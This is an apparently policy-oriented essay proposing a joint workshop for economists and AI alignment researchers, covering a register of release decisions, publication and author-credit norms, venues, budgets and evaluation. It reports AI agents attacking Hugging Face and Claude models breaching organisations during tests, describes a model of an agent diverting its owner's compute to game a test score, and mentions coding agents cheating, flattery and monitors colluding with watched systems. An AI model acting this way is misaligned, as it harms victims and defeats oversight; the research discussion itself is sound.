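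The incidents of summer 2026 are better documented. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

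An economist could ask whether the public learns of a problem sooner when the victim notices it than when the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it within days, while some of Anthropic's cases may have taken about three months to become public. But there are only a few incidents to compare, and the lag also depends on how hard each company searched its records. A public scandal at one company gives others a reason to go through old tests, so disclosures can cluster in time even if the accidents did not.

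The incidents might also show how a developer responds to causing harm. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, but comparing its conduct before and after the attack could not separate the effect of the attack's lessons from that of heavy publicity and the threat of regulation. Share prices, which helped with data breaches, would not help here because OpenAI was still a private company. The most useful figure would be the cost of the attack to OpenAI compared with the cost to everyone else, but the press mostly reported numbers of agents and messages.

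### What nobody outside can see

Economists lack four kinds of record that would help them study how much care a developer takes. One is safety spending. Cunningham and colleagues want the laboratories to fill gaps in the data, but the largest gaps concern the speed of AI progress, such as spending on researchers and experiments, and don't include safety spending. Jones had to guess how effective such spending is. Totals from each company might not be comparable, because one might count work to reduce a model's flattery as safety and another as product improvement. The engineers who do the work would have to agree on what to include.

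The second gap is data on near misses, such as when a test catches a dangerous behaviour before release. Serious accidents are so rare that a few years of data on them will provide little evidence about which precautions work. Near misses happen more often, but they are hard to define, as METR found when it had to decide what counted as cheating.

Contracts and insurance policies would show who pays when a system fails. For example, if a contract limits a developer's liability to the customer's annual fee, the developer bears only a small share of a large loss, regardless of the general liability rules. Economists would need to know those limits, how much insurance the developer holds and the conditions its insurer sets.

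The fourth gap is the history of release decisions. The public knows when a company launches a model, but rarely when it had planned to, who objected, or which models it held back. An economist who studies only released models sees only those that someone judged safe enough. If a company cancels every release that fails its tests, its released models might look equally safe whether it spent a lot or a little on making them safe, though the spending would have changed how many it had to cancel.

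### A register of release decisions

A shared dataset could start with developers' decisions about whether to release a model to a wider group of people, such as their own staff, selected customers or the public. Each decision would have its own row, including decisions to cancel a release, so a model that went through all three stages would have three rows.

| What the register records | Who reports it | When |
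|---|---|---|
| Planned days of safety testing and planned release date | Developer | Before testing starts |
| Staff hours and computing power spent on safety tests | Developer | On the day of the decision |
| Near misses and testers' objections | Developer; an outside evaluator checks a sample | On the day of the decision |
| Decision to release, restrict, delay or cancel | Developer | On the day of the decision |
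| Lead over the best rival, or distance behind it | The register's staff, from METR's and Epoch's data | On the day of the decision |
| Limits on liability and insurance | Developer and insurer | Once a year |
| Accidents, with costs to the developer and to others | Developer, customers and outside victims | For 180 days after release |

The timing of the reports matters as much as their content. If a developer files a plan for four weeks of testing before it starts, it cannot test for two and later claim that two was always the plan. Outside victims can report accidents that the developer missed, and Hugging Face did so.

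A university or a statistical office could hold the data. Economists would send it their programs, and its staff would run them and check that the results revealed nothing confidential. Readers could identify the companies even without their names, because there are few leading laboratories and their launch dates are public. Averages can also reveal a single company's figures. If three laboratories spend an average of 5% of their budgets on safety, and two of them tell each other that they spend 3% and 4%, those two can work out that the third spends 8%. The register should therefore publish relationships between variables, such as how testing time changes with a company's lead, and wait perhaps a year before doing so.

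Lawsuits are a harder problem, since developers would record fewer near misses if victims could use the register's records in court. But if the law protected everything developers reported, they could keep evidence out of court by reporting it. A reasonable compromise would protect the register's copy and leave the developer's own documents open to the courts. American pilots have reported near misses to NASA since 1976, partly because NASA doesn't license or punish them.

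Developers would also need a reason to take part. As Moore points out, a firm that shares information about attacks helps other firms as well as itself, so firms share too little. Once enough companies had joined to hide each one's figures, the register could show each contributor how its testing time compared with the group's. A government or a large customer could make participation a condition of a contract. A voluntary register would probably attract the most careful companies first, so its figures would make the industry look safer than it is.

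An economist could use the register to test directly whether competition makes developers cut safety work. The test would compare the planned days of testing with the actual days, and check whether the cut was larger when a rival released a stronger model during the tests. If developers cut an average of two days without such a release and eight days with one, the estimated effect of the release would be six days.

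The register might be large enough for this after a year. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, five laboratories make 40 decisions between them, and a rival releases a stronger model during 15 of those. If cuts typically vary by about eight days between decisions, the estimate of six days would have a standard error of about 2.6 days, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a three-day effect with the same confidence would take about four years. Accidents would be much harder to study, because even if one release in ten led to an accident, 40 decisions would produce about four at most.

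The comparison has weaknesses that a machine-learning researcher could help with. A rival might release its model early because it has heard that a competitor is about to launch, so the economist should use the rival's planned release date to decide which decisions were exposed to the release. Developers might pad their plans so that they never appear to cut anything. A shorter test may also be just as good if new tools have made testing faster, but only someone who knows the tests could judge that.

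Comparing near misses between companies would be more misleading, because a company that tests more will find more of them. Security economists had this problem when they found that firms that spent more on security suffered more attacks. Moore explains that such results can be spurious, because valuable targets both spend more and attract more attackers. One study that accounted for the firms' industries and the timing of their spending found that firms with more protections suffered fewer incidents. With several years of data, economists could try the same approach on AI developers and begin to estimate how much an extra week of testing reduces the damage to other people. The worked example of a careless developer used an assumed value for this.

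## How would economists and machine-learning researchers share credit?

An economist and a machine-learning researcher who analysed such a register together would still have to decide where to publish the result and whose name to put first. Universities hire and promote people largely on their publications, and the two fields count publications differently. If a workshop's founders ignored this, the careers of their youngest participants would suffer.

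### Two ways of counting papers

Economists circulate long working papers, sometimes for years, and submit them to one journal at a time. Five general journals matter most to a career, and they accept about 6% of submissions. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, collected submission and acceptance dates from four of those five and one other leading journal. Papers that appeared in 2012 and 2013 took more than two years on average to go from submission to acceptance (just under 25 months, according to a summary on the World Bank's blog). The average was slightly over a year at three leading journals in political science and psychology, and six months at *Nature* and another science journal. The economics journals were no faster in 2020. The full wait is often longer, because these figures exclude time spent at journals that rejected the paper.

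Slow referees explain only part of the delay. A typical paper goes through three rounds of submission, and its authors spend about ten months revising it, about as long as the journal spends considering it. An invitation to revise does little for an author's career in the meantime, because journals still reject many revised papers.

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly through large yearly conferences. Referees judge a main text of eight to ten pages, with details in an appendix, and authors usually get an answer within about four months. The average article in the journal Theoretical Economics ran to 41 pages in 2025. A doctoral student in machine learning often graduates with several refereed papers, while an economics student may look for a first job with one long unpublished paper.

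The order of the names also means different things in the two fields. *Alphabetized co-authorship in economics reconsidered* (Wohlrabe and Bornmann, 2022) examined more than 125,000 multi-author economics articles published between 1990 and 2013. About 70% listed the authors alphabetically: 80% of those with two authors and 54% of those with more. Two names fall into alphabetical order by chance half the time, so the 80% suggests that about 60% of pairs used it on purpose. In the five leading journals, between 83% and 96% of joint papers were alphabetical. The custom has weakened since about 2005, and *Order and disorder*, a blog post with data up to 2024, reports a continuing decline.

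In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has supervised it. Readers used to that convention may give too much credit to the first author of a paper that lists its authors alphabetically, as LSE's *Alphabetical name ordering is discriminatory and harmful to collaborations* (2018) warns. Wohlrabe and Bornmann cite research finding that economists are more likely to depart from alphabetical order when the authors' reputations differ widely. An economist who sees the names out of order may therefore wrongly conclude that the first author did far more than the others.

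### How committees guess who did what

Committees increasingly have to judge joint work. Kuld and O'Hagan found that the share of economics articles with a single author fell from half in 1996 to just over a quarter in 2014.

Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (*Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, 2020) studied 613 economists who were considered for tenure, a permanent post, at 35 leading American economics departments between 1985 and 2014. An extra joint paper was associated with a 7.4% rise in a man's chance of tenure and a 4.7% rise in a woman's. Men who wrote with others did as well as comparable men who wrote alone, so committees seem to have given men nearly full credit for shared work. The gap was much smaller for women who wrote with other women.

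Women might have contributed less to their papers with men, so Sarsons and colleagues ran experiments on how people assign credit. Participants saw only the combined score of two people on a quiz and predicted how well each would do on later quizzes. When the subject was one that people associate with men, participants relied on that stereotype and predicted lower scores for the women.

An economics committee has to guess more when a paper joins two fields, because it can't easily tell whether the machine-learning part was difficult. Nobody seems to have measured how committees treat such papers. The tenure study also left out business schools, where many WEIS participants worked. Sociology gives a rough idea of how much first authorship counts in a field where author order carries information. Sarsons and colleagues found that sociologists with more first-author papers were more likely to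 get tenure.

### One paper and two careers

Suppose Adams, an economist, comes up for tenure in three years, and Young, a doctoral student in machine learning, will look for a job in 18 months. They test whether language models respond to a promised share of output. Adams designs the contracts and works out what the theory predicts, while Young builds the simulated business and runs the models.

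Economists usually list authors alphabetically, while machine-learning researchers usually put the person who led the work first and the supervisor last. Suppose a student named Young leads a paper supervised by Adams. If they sign it "Adams and Young", machine-learning readers will think that Adams led the work. If they sign it "Young and Adams", economists will notice that the names are out of alphabetical order and may think that Adams did little. If the student were Adams and the supervisor Young, "Adams and Young" would suit both fields.

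The choice of where to publish is harder to settle by luck. A full paper at a machine-learning conference would give Young a refereed publication well before he looks for a job. But some economics journals won't consider results that have already appeared in conference proceedings, so Adams might lose the journal article her department wants.

If they send the paper to a leading economics journal instead, acceptance would take about 25 months on average, which is seven months too late for Young but leaves Adams 11 months to spare. She would have time for a few quick rejections, since Theoretical Economics took 67 days on average to reach a first decision in 2023/24, but not for a rejection after a year of revisions. Young would also have to help with those revisions after starting a new job with an employer that might not value the result.

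They could also present the paper at a workshop that publishes nothing. Both would get useful comments and keep their other options. But Young would have only a talk to put on his CV, and Adams would lose several months if she waited for the comments before submitting to a journal. Afterwards they would still have to choose between the conference and the journal.

### What WEIS and EC already do

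The conflict arises because archival publication counts as the final version of a paper and can bar it from appearing in a journal. WEIS avoids this conflict by not publishing refereed proceedings. Anonymous referees still choose the papers. Authors can use their own field's usual format and then submit a revised version to a special issue of the *Journal of Cybersecurity*.

WEIS's *Call for Papers* bars papers from being under review elsewhere while WEIS considers them, which in 2026 meant from 1 February to 6 March. One of the largest machine-learning conferences usually closes its submissions around the end of January, so a machine-learning student might have to choose between the two. The special issue appears in a cybersecurity journal, which suits someone in an information school, but an economics department would probably give it much less weight than one of the five leading economics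 journals.

The alignment workshop in Rome was also non-archival, and it went further than WEIS by welcoming recently published work. An economist with a journal article and a student with a conference paper could both have presented there without risk. The drawback is that a hiring committee can learn very little from a place on the programme.

After the main EC conference accepts a paper, authors can publish it in full or ask for only a one-page abstract with a link to the complete text. The abstract keeps the paper eligible for journals that refuse work already published in proceedings. EC's 2026 *Call for Papers* also let authors submit a paper that was already at a journal, provided the journal had not accepted it or asked for revisions by EC's deadline.

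| Venue in 2026 | What it publishes | Can the paper go to a journal later? | Can it go to another archival conference later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEIS | No refereed proceedings | Yes | WEIS doesn't forbid it |
| Rome alignment workshop | Nothing | Yes | The workshop doesn't forbid it |
| EC, one-page abstract | An abstract and a link | Yes | No |
| EC, full paper | The whole paper | Only at some journals | No |

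The abstract option would suit Adams better than Young. EC took 14 weeks in 2026 to reach a final decision, so he would soon have an acceptance from a respected conference. But EC treats the abstract as an archival acceptance, so he could not send the work to a machine-learning conference. How much this would hurt him depends on whether potential employers know what EC is.

EC also passes its referees' reports to a partner journal if the authors wish. In 2026 the partners included all of the five leading economics journals except the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The organisers expect sharing reports to speed up decisions but don't promise acceptance. In the middle of the range that Hadavand and colleagues describe, a paper spends ten months with the journal. Reusing reports could save at most those ten months, since the authors would still need time to revise the paper.

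A workshop could also shorten revisions if its partner journal accepted or rejected papers as submitted. The journal *Economic Inquiry* has offered authors this choice since 2007. Nine in ten of the papers accepted on this fast track were accepted within 7.5 months, compared with 17 months on the ordinary track. Teams with a member five to ten years past the doctorate, when tenure decisions are often close, were over a third more likely to choose the fast track. However, a paper with one fixable flaw is rejected, with no chance to revise it.

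### Can an economist publish a paper about extinction?

Even a workshop with perfect rules would not help Adams if journals rejected her subject. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* warns that such work may be hard to publish when its model has a *corner solution*, an answer at the very end of the possible range, such as never using AI at all. If a model treats extinction as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every benefit, so the answer is always to stop using AI, whatever the other numbers are. A referee may reasonably ask what the paper adds.

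Jones's *The AI Dilemma* mostly avoided this problem because he treated extinction as a large but finite loss and his answers depend on his assumptions. Stopping at once was the answer in only some cases. The paper's publication in a good journal is therefore consistent with the warning.

Jones's paper was also only one of roughly 34 that the journal published in 2024. The journal publishes eight or nine papers in each of its four yearly issues, according to Gentzkow's *Report of the Editor*. Jones's model also describes a whole economy, whereas the warning is about microeconomic models, such as a contract between a user and an AI system. The closest published examples are the models of misaligned advisers at EC, and they too keep the possible harm finite.

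Rejections also would not settle whether editors avoid the subject of extinction. If the leading journals accepted 6% of papers on every subject, ten good papers about extinction would still all be rejected more than half the time. Answering the question would require comparing what happens to similar papers that do and don't discuss extinction, and journals keep most of that information private.

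For now, Adams would be wise to model a catastrophe as a very large loss and show how the best decision changes with the size of that loss. This could exclude some useful work. A regulator may badly need to know that no safeguard is good enough in certain conditions, even if journal editors find the result dull. A workshop could accept a paper with that result, and the same guide suggests that such questions may be more useful to readers outside universities.

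### Written rules for a joint workshop

The workshop should require authors to agree in writing on the order of names before they begin, and to reconsider it once, when they have a draft. The simplest default is to follow the convention of the field where the full paper will appear, with a first-page note on whether the order is alphabetical or reflects contribution. If an author works for an AI laboratory, the agreement should also limit how long the laboratory may take to review the text.

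Readers will often miss the note, because reference lists show only the names and an "et al." citation may show only the first. Negotiating early also favours the senior person, who can more easily walk away. But abandoning alphabetical order probably wouldn't reduce a paper's readership. Wohlrabe and Bornmann found almost no link between alphabetical order and citations, though they could not show what causes citations and did not study promotions.

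Each paper should also list who developed the model, proved the results, built the experiment, ran it and wrote the text. *CRediT* is a standard list of such roles, but only about 30% of research publications in one large database used it in 2024, according to *Order and disorder*. If Adams and Young included such a statement, an economics committee could see that she wrote the theory, whatever the order of the names. The statement should also cover the use of AI systems. EC does not let authors list an AI system as a co-author, and asks those who generate whole paragraphs or tables to describe the tool and the prompts in an appendix.

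Outsiders can't check a contribution statement, and a list of roles doesn't show how hard each one was. Some people also benefit from the present vagueness. A male economist who now gets nearly full credit for a joint paper would get less if he were listed as having done a third of the work. Women who write with men might gain, since committees would have to guess less about who did what. Some of the people whose support the workshop needs would therefore have a reason to resist the rule.

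For larger projects, the workshop could invite paired papers. Young would be first author of a short paper on the experiment for a machine-learning conference, and Adams would lead a longer paper on the theory for an economics journal, with its authors listed alphabetically. The workshop would review the two together and give them one presentation slot, so the audience would still hear the whole argument.

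The pair must divide the findings between two papers without overlap, because EC, for example, rejects a paper if any of its contributions has already appeared in a journal or an archival conference. That makes more work for both authors, and some projects can't be divided this way. If the main discovery is that the models ignore the promised share, the theory paper has little to report without the experiment, and the experiment is hard to interpret without the theory. Adams and Young would then do better to publish one paper and decide openly which of them will accept less credit.

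## What would the workshop look like, and is a new one needed?

The founders need an event whose organisers will take on paired papers, written agreements on credit and a shared dataset. They could start a new annual workshop, ask EC or the NBER for a permanent track, or ask WEIS for a session.

### Three places to hold it

A session at WEIS would be the quickest and cheapest option. Authors had to submit by 1 February for the June 2026 workshop. If 2027 follows the same timetable, an author who starts in October 2026 could present about eight months later. Three alignment papers would fill one 75-minute session. WEIS's *Sponsorship* puts attendance at 100 to 150 people a year, but few of them work on alignment. WEIS's *Accepted Papers* for 2026 lists 20 papers, none of them on alignment, and the closest is about cybercriminals' use of AI tools. However, some of the authors have skills that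 were scarce at the Rome workshop. One team estimated the social cost of corporate data breaches, and another used data on firms to study how attacks affect their security spending. Economists need to answer similar questions about AI developers.

EC would also cost the organisers little, because it supplies rooms and catering. SIGecom's *Registration* lists 2026 fees of €75 to €175 for the workshops alone and €380 to €850 for the whole conference. A half-day workshop has to compete with others, though. EC'26 ran five at once that afternoon, including one by Google Research on using AI for research in economics and computation.

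A permanent track would give alignment papers their own referees. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large AI conference, created an alignment track for 2026. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* listed a submission deadline of 1 August 2025 and a decision date of 8 November. But EC may not have enough papers to justify a track. It accepted 26% of submissions in 2026, including three alignment papers, which suggests that it received only about a dozen submissions on alignment.

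The NBER could bring in the leading economists who seldom came to WEIS. But it mostly invites its participants, so a student like Young could not simply submit a paper.

| Option | Cost to the organisers | Earliest likely date | Who would come | Who would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New workshop | About $93,000 a year after fees | June 2027 | About 60 people, half from each field | People who only attend established events |
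| Workshop or track at EC | Mostly travel | July 2027 for a workshop, 2028 for a track | Theorists from both fields | Lawyers, insurers and most laboratory engineers |
| Track at the NBER | Little, if its funders pay | Autumn 2027, if its organisers agree | Leading American economists | Newcomers and most machine-learning researchers |
| Session at WEIS | Mostly travel | June 2027 | People from business schools, law, computing and insurance | Most alignment researchers |

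A new workshop is worth the extra money only if it brings together equal numbers of economists and alignment researchers and gives them time to work on data together, which existing workshops can't easily do. It could save money by meeting straight after WEIS in the same city. In 2011 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $33,411 towards WEIS and a separate workshop on cybersecurity incentives that followed it. In 2013 WEIS added a day on regulation, and NSF reported that the US Departments of Homeland Security, the Treasury and Commerce all sent people.

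### A first edition

The first edition should last two days and have about 60 participants, with one chair from economics and one from machine learning. A third person should host it, so that the chairs can focus on choosing papers. The Workshop on Security and Human Behaviour (SHB), which split off from WEIS, had a useful rule of aiming for equal numbers of social scientists and computer scientists. NSF helped by paying travel costs for social science professors as well as students. But SHB takes no submissions, according to its *Security and Human Behavior 2026*. The new workshop should take them, because it aims to recruit people the organizers don't already know.

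The call for papers should fit on one page and name a few problems that neither field can solve alone. UK AISI's research agenda contains 14 sample problems for economists, which is too many for one page. They are all about how AI systems behave or how people should deal with them, and none is about competition between developers or their liability. The call could take its middle two questions from that agenda and add two more:

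- How much weight should training give to a measure that a model can raise without helping anyone?
- How can people safely use a system that they know is misaligned?
- What rules would stop an AI monitor from colluding with the system it watches?
- How does a developer's care change when a rival is close behind, or when other people would bear the damage?

*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* advises economists to ask people who work on a risk what they need before starting a project. The chairs should ask a few engineers the same question before they settle the list. Applicants would then send two pages, as for the first WEIS, and hear back within two weeks.

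As Anderson and Varian did, the founders could also invite people who have written isolated papers. They could start with the references in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper cites Ely and Szentes on AI as software that spreads by natural selection, Chassang on whether alignment survives when many agents interact, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on speed and safety.

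Pinter's own paper shows why these authors would benefit from meeting engineers. In his model, a firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which diverts part of it to raising a score that the owner doesn't value, such as its result on a test it has gamed. The agent cares about both the firm's profit and the score, so it diverts capacity until one more unit would lower profit by as much as it would raise the score. If it has already diverted *b* units, the next adds ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*) to the score, where ψ and *b*₀ are constants.

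With invented values of 10 for ψ, 5 for *b*₀ and 1 for the profit on each unit of useful capacity, the agent diverts 5 units. A 20% chance of an accident that destroys half of everyone's income would cut expected profit by a tenth but leave the score unchanged, so the agent would divert 6.1 units. Market prices can push the other way. When agents divert capacity, employees have less AI work to build on, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable. If its profit rose to 1.1 a unit and there were no accident risk, the agent would divert only 4.1 units.

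Nobody has measured the numbers that determine which effect is larger. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied that agents divert relatively little. This was a reasonable start, but a model's estimate of AI agents' misconduct is weak evidence. An engineer who runs coding agents could measure how quickly a test score rises as an agent uses more computing power to game the test.

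The data session should let the two groups make such measurements. A month beforehand, METR or a laboratory would send participants records of programming runs in which models sometimes cheated. Mixed teams would look for what made cheating more common, such as the difficulty of solving the task honestly, and spend 90 minutes comparing answers. They could also discuss what a register of release decisions would need to record.

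Twelve full papers at 40 minutes each would take eight hours. Each paper would get 20 minutes for the author, ten for a discussant from the other field, and ten for the audience. On the first morning, staff from AI labs would have 90 minutes to describe failures they don't fully understand, so that economists hear about the problems before presenting their techniques.

Talks on unfinished work would get an hour, enough for twelve at the five-minute limit WEIS set in 2026. WEIS held these talks in the last hour of the last day, when people were about to leave. The end of the first afternoon would be better, because a student with a half-formed idea could then find a collaborator at dinner.

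### What it would cost

No comparable event seems to publish its accounts, so the estimate below combines published fees and grants with some guesses. WEIS's *Registration* for 2019 lists guest prices of at least $155 for the workshop dinner and $45 for the opening reception. Adding a third for inflation, plus lunches and coffee, gives about $400 per person. Students who registered early that year paid $175 for the whole event, less than the guest price of the two evenings, so sponsors must have covered part of the cost of their places.

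Travel grants for students are small. NSF awarded $5,000 for about five students to attend SHB in 2025 and $12,000 for about ten to attend a software security conference, according to two notices titled *Travel*. Both awards cover only students based in the United States, so the budget assumes $1,500 per student to allow for some from abroad. Twenty students would be more than the 12 whom NSF supported at WEIS in 2017. Penn State's *Support for the Thirteenth Workshop on the Economics of Information Security* shows a $10,000 grant for 2014, all of it to help students attend.

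| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meals and coffee | 60 people at $400 | $24,000 |
| Room and equipment | Guess, at a university | $6,000 |
| Travel for doctoral students | 20 at $1,500 | $30,000 |
| Travel for invited authors | 8 at $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Part-time coordinator | Guess | $15,000 |
| Preparing the data | Guess | $10,000 |
| Reserve | About 10% | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$111,000** |
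| Fees | 24 academics at $500 and 8 company staff at $750 | −$18,000 |
| **To raise** | | **$93,000** |

Three editions would therefore need about $280,000, close to the lowest annual salary OpenAI advertises for an economist. The founders could cut the cost of the first edition to about $50,000 by supporting only ten students, asking invited authors to pay their own way, and doing without a coordinator or prepared data. But they would mostly be cutting things that an existing conference doesn't offer.

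### Are there enough venues already?

A sceptic could point out that economists and alignment researchers already meet at events such as those at Cornell, Paris and Rome. *London Alignment Workshop* lists Gillian Hadfield and Vincent Conitzer among the speakers in March 2026, so the alignment field's own series already invites people who know economic theory. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third meeting in Berkeley in May, with a talk on how a pause in AI development might work. A new event would take up more of the same few people's time.

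More venues would not help if too few papers are being written. EC probably received a dozen or so alignment submissions, which suggests such a shortage, though some authors may not have submitted because they expected EC's referees to reject the subject.

The founders could easily check whether a new workshop is needed by asking the organisers of the Rome workshop how many submissions they received, and how many came from people who had never been to EC. They could also ask the authors whom Pinter cites where they tried to present their work. If most of them had found a suitable audience, the money would be better spent on research grants. If more than half of the applicants to the first call had already spoken in Rome or at Cornell, the workshop would mostly be reuniting people who know one another.

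### Can a yearly workshop keep up?

In 2026, the WEIS deadline was four months before the workshop. If AI systems' time horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated, they grow more than twofold in four months and about seventeenfold in a year. The best models tested for a paper in January could be obsolete by June.

How much this matters depends on the paper. Akerlof published his argument about used cars in 1970, and security economists still found it useful more than 30 years later, but a measurement of how often a particular model cheats may be out of date within weeks. The alignment series meets more than once a year. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* records a meeting in December 2025, and the series went on to London in March and Seoul in July. A new workshop could hold short online sessions between its yearly meetings and accept five-minute talks until the day before.

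The organisers could test whether a yearly meeting is frequent enough by rerunning the first edition's experiments on the newest models a year later. If most of the conclusions no longer held, the workshop should meet more often or leave that kind of measurement to the laboratories.

### Would economists drift towards jobs and growth?

Economists can find journals, data and employers more easily if they study AI's effects on work, which may be why none of the NBER workshop's nine papers was on safety. An alignment workshop could accept slightly more papers on wages each year until it became another conference on the economics of AI.

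WEIS also broadened while remaining recognisably about security. According to Anderson, it had a keynote on neuroeconomics in 2011, and a 2012 paper found worse data security at hospitals in cities where hospital groups compete. Programme committees can therefore allow some variety, provided that every paper bears on how an AI system behaves or how much care its developer takes. They shouldn't reject a paper just because it mentions wages. Pinter's model depends on wages, but it is about an AI agent that misuses its owner's resources.

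Two people could independently classify each year's papers by this rule. A fall in the share that qualifies, from nearly all to half, would be a clear warning. Tracking what the economists publish elsewhere would be even more useful, because someone might present one alignment paper to get a free trip and then return to labour economics.

### Who would pay, and what would they want?

Laboratories are obvious sponsors because they have money and an interest in the subject, but they could discourage research on liability or on whether they neglect safety. They already have some influence over alignment meetings. The programme committee of the San Diego workshop included people from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also help fund UK AISI's Alignment Project.

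WEIS seeks sponsors too, and advertises the chance to meet doctoral students they might hire. Its top tier starts at $20,000 in 2026, twice what WEIS asked for in 2016. One laboratory paying that much would cover more than a fifth of what the alignment workshop needs to raise. A limit of $10,000 per laboratory would keep the combined contributions of three laboratories under a third of the total. The money could go into a common fund for student travel. Nobody should referee a paper about their own employer or its close rivals.

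These rules don't deal with a laboratory's power to withhold data, which may matter more than its money. They also wouldn't help if young economists avoided criticising companies they hoped to work for.

The organisers could test for bias among referees by sending a sample of submissions, both accepted and rejected, to a second panel with no ties to laboratories. If the second panel would have accepted many more of the papers that criticise sponsors, the sponsors have probably influenced the programme, directly or not. This test cannot detect papers that researchers decided not to write, but interviews with people who left the field might reveal some of them.

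### Are economists explaining the wrong thing?

Economists who look for incentive problems in AI alignment will usually find some. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that an economic system at odds with human wellbeing and the environment creates "substantial barriers" to aligning AI. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why one training run goes wrong and another succeeds. Even a developer with no rivals and full liability for any damage could train a system that learns the wrong goal.

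*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the narrower claim that alignment needs continuing maintenance. It argues that a given amount of human oversight can keep systems aligned only up to a certain point, beyond which alignment decays unless institutions add more oversight. It also warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Engineers can test for shared blind spots by giving two models the same faulty work and seeing whether they miss the same errors more often than chance would predict. If they don't, the economic argument for more human checkers is weaker.

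Researchers could use the flattering GPT-4o update to separate the two kinds of explanation. A university group with no customers could train a small model on users' ratings. If that model also learned to flatter, commercial pressure would not be necessary for the behaviour, although it might still explain why a company collected such ratings or released its own model despite its testers' doubts. If the university's model didn't flatter, the researchers would have to check whether its size or training method explained the difference before blaming commercial pressure.

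The call for papers could ask anyone who explains a failure by incentives to give the best technical explanation too, along with a result that would distinguish the two. Discussants from machine learning would help, because they are more likely than economists to know of a case where the failure happened without the supposed incentive. The same rule should apply to engineers who propose a technical remedy that developers would have no reason to adopt.

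### Measuring a three-year trial

Attendance figures don't show whether anyone changed what they worked on, but funders often use them because they are easy to collect. NSF's report on WEIS in 2013, for example, counts about 20 junior academics and lists the organisations represented. The founders should publish their measures and targets before the first call. The targets below are guesses about what would justify the cost. For these targets, an economist is anyone with a doctorate or current post in economics, since many WEIS economists worked in business schools.

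| Measure | What counts | Target after three editions |
|---|---|---|
| First-time economist authors | Economists who give a full or five-minute talk on alignment and had not written on it before | 25 |
| Return rate | Share of those authors from the first two editions who submit again the next year | One in three |
| Papers written across fields | Public papers by an economist and a machine-learning researcher who had not worked together before | 10 |
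| Results in use | A laboratory or regulator changes a training method, test or rule and confirms that a workshop paper influenced it | One would be a good result |

The last target is low because WEIS took much longer than three years to influence law. In 2008, six years after the first workshop, Anderson and three colleagues wrote a report for the EU's network security agency recommending that Europe require companies to disclose data breaches. By 2012 the European Commission had put such a rule in a draft regulation. A laboratory can change a training method much faster than the EU can pass a law, but it might not say why.

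Even if the workshop met all the targets, its participants might have done the same work without it. Comparing them with rejected applicants would help, but the referees will have picked the people they thought most promising, so a lottery would make the comparison fairer. The chairs would accept the strongest applicants and reject the weakest, then draw lots for 20 places among the 40 in between. Just before the next workshop, they would check how many people in each group of 20 had posted a paper on alignment.

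Suppose that eight of the 20 lottery winners had done so, and three of the 20 losers. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its standard error is about 14 points, so one year would not be convincing. If three editions gave the same shares, the standard error would fall to about 8 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The last results would arrive a year after the third workshop. The lottery also needs enough applicants to fill the middle group. If only 50 people applied to the first workshop, all of them would get places.
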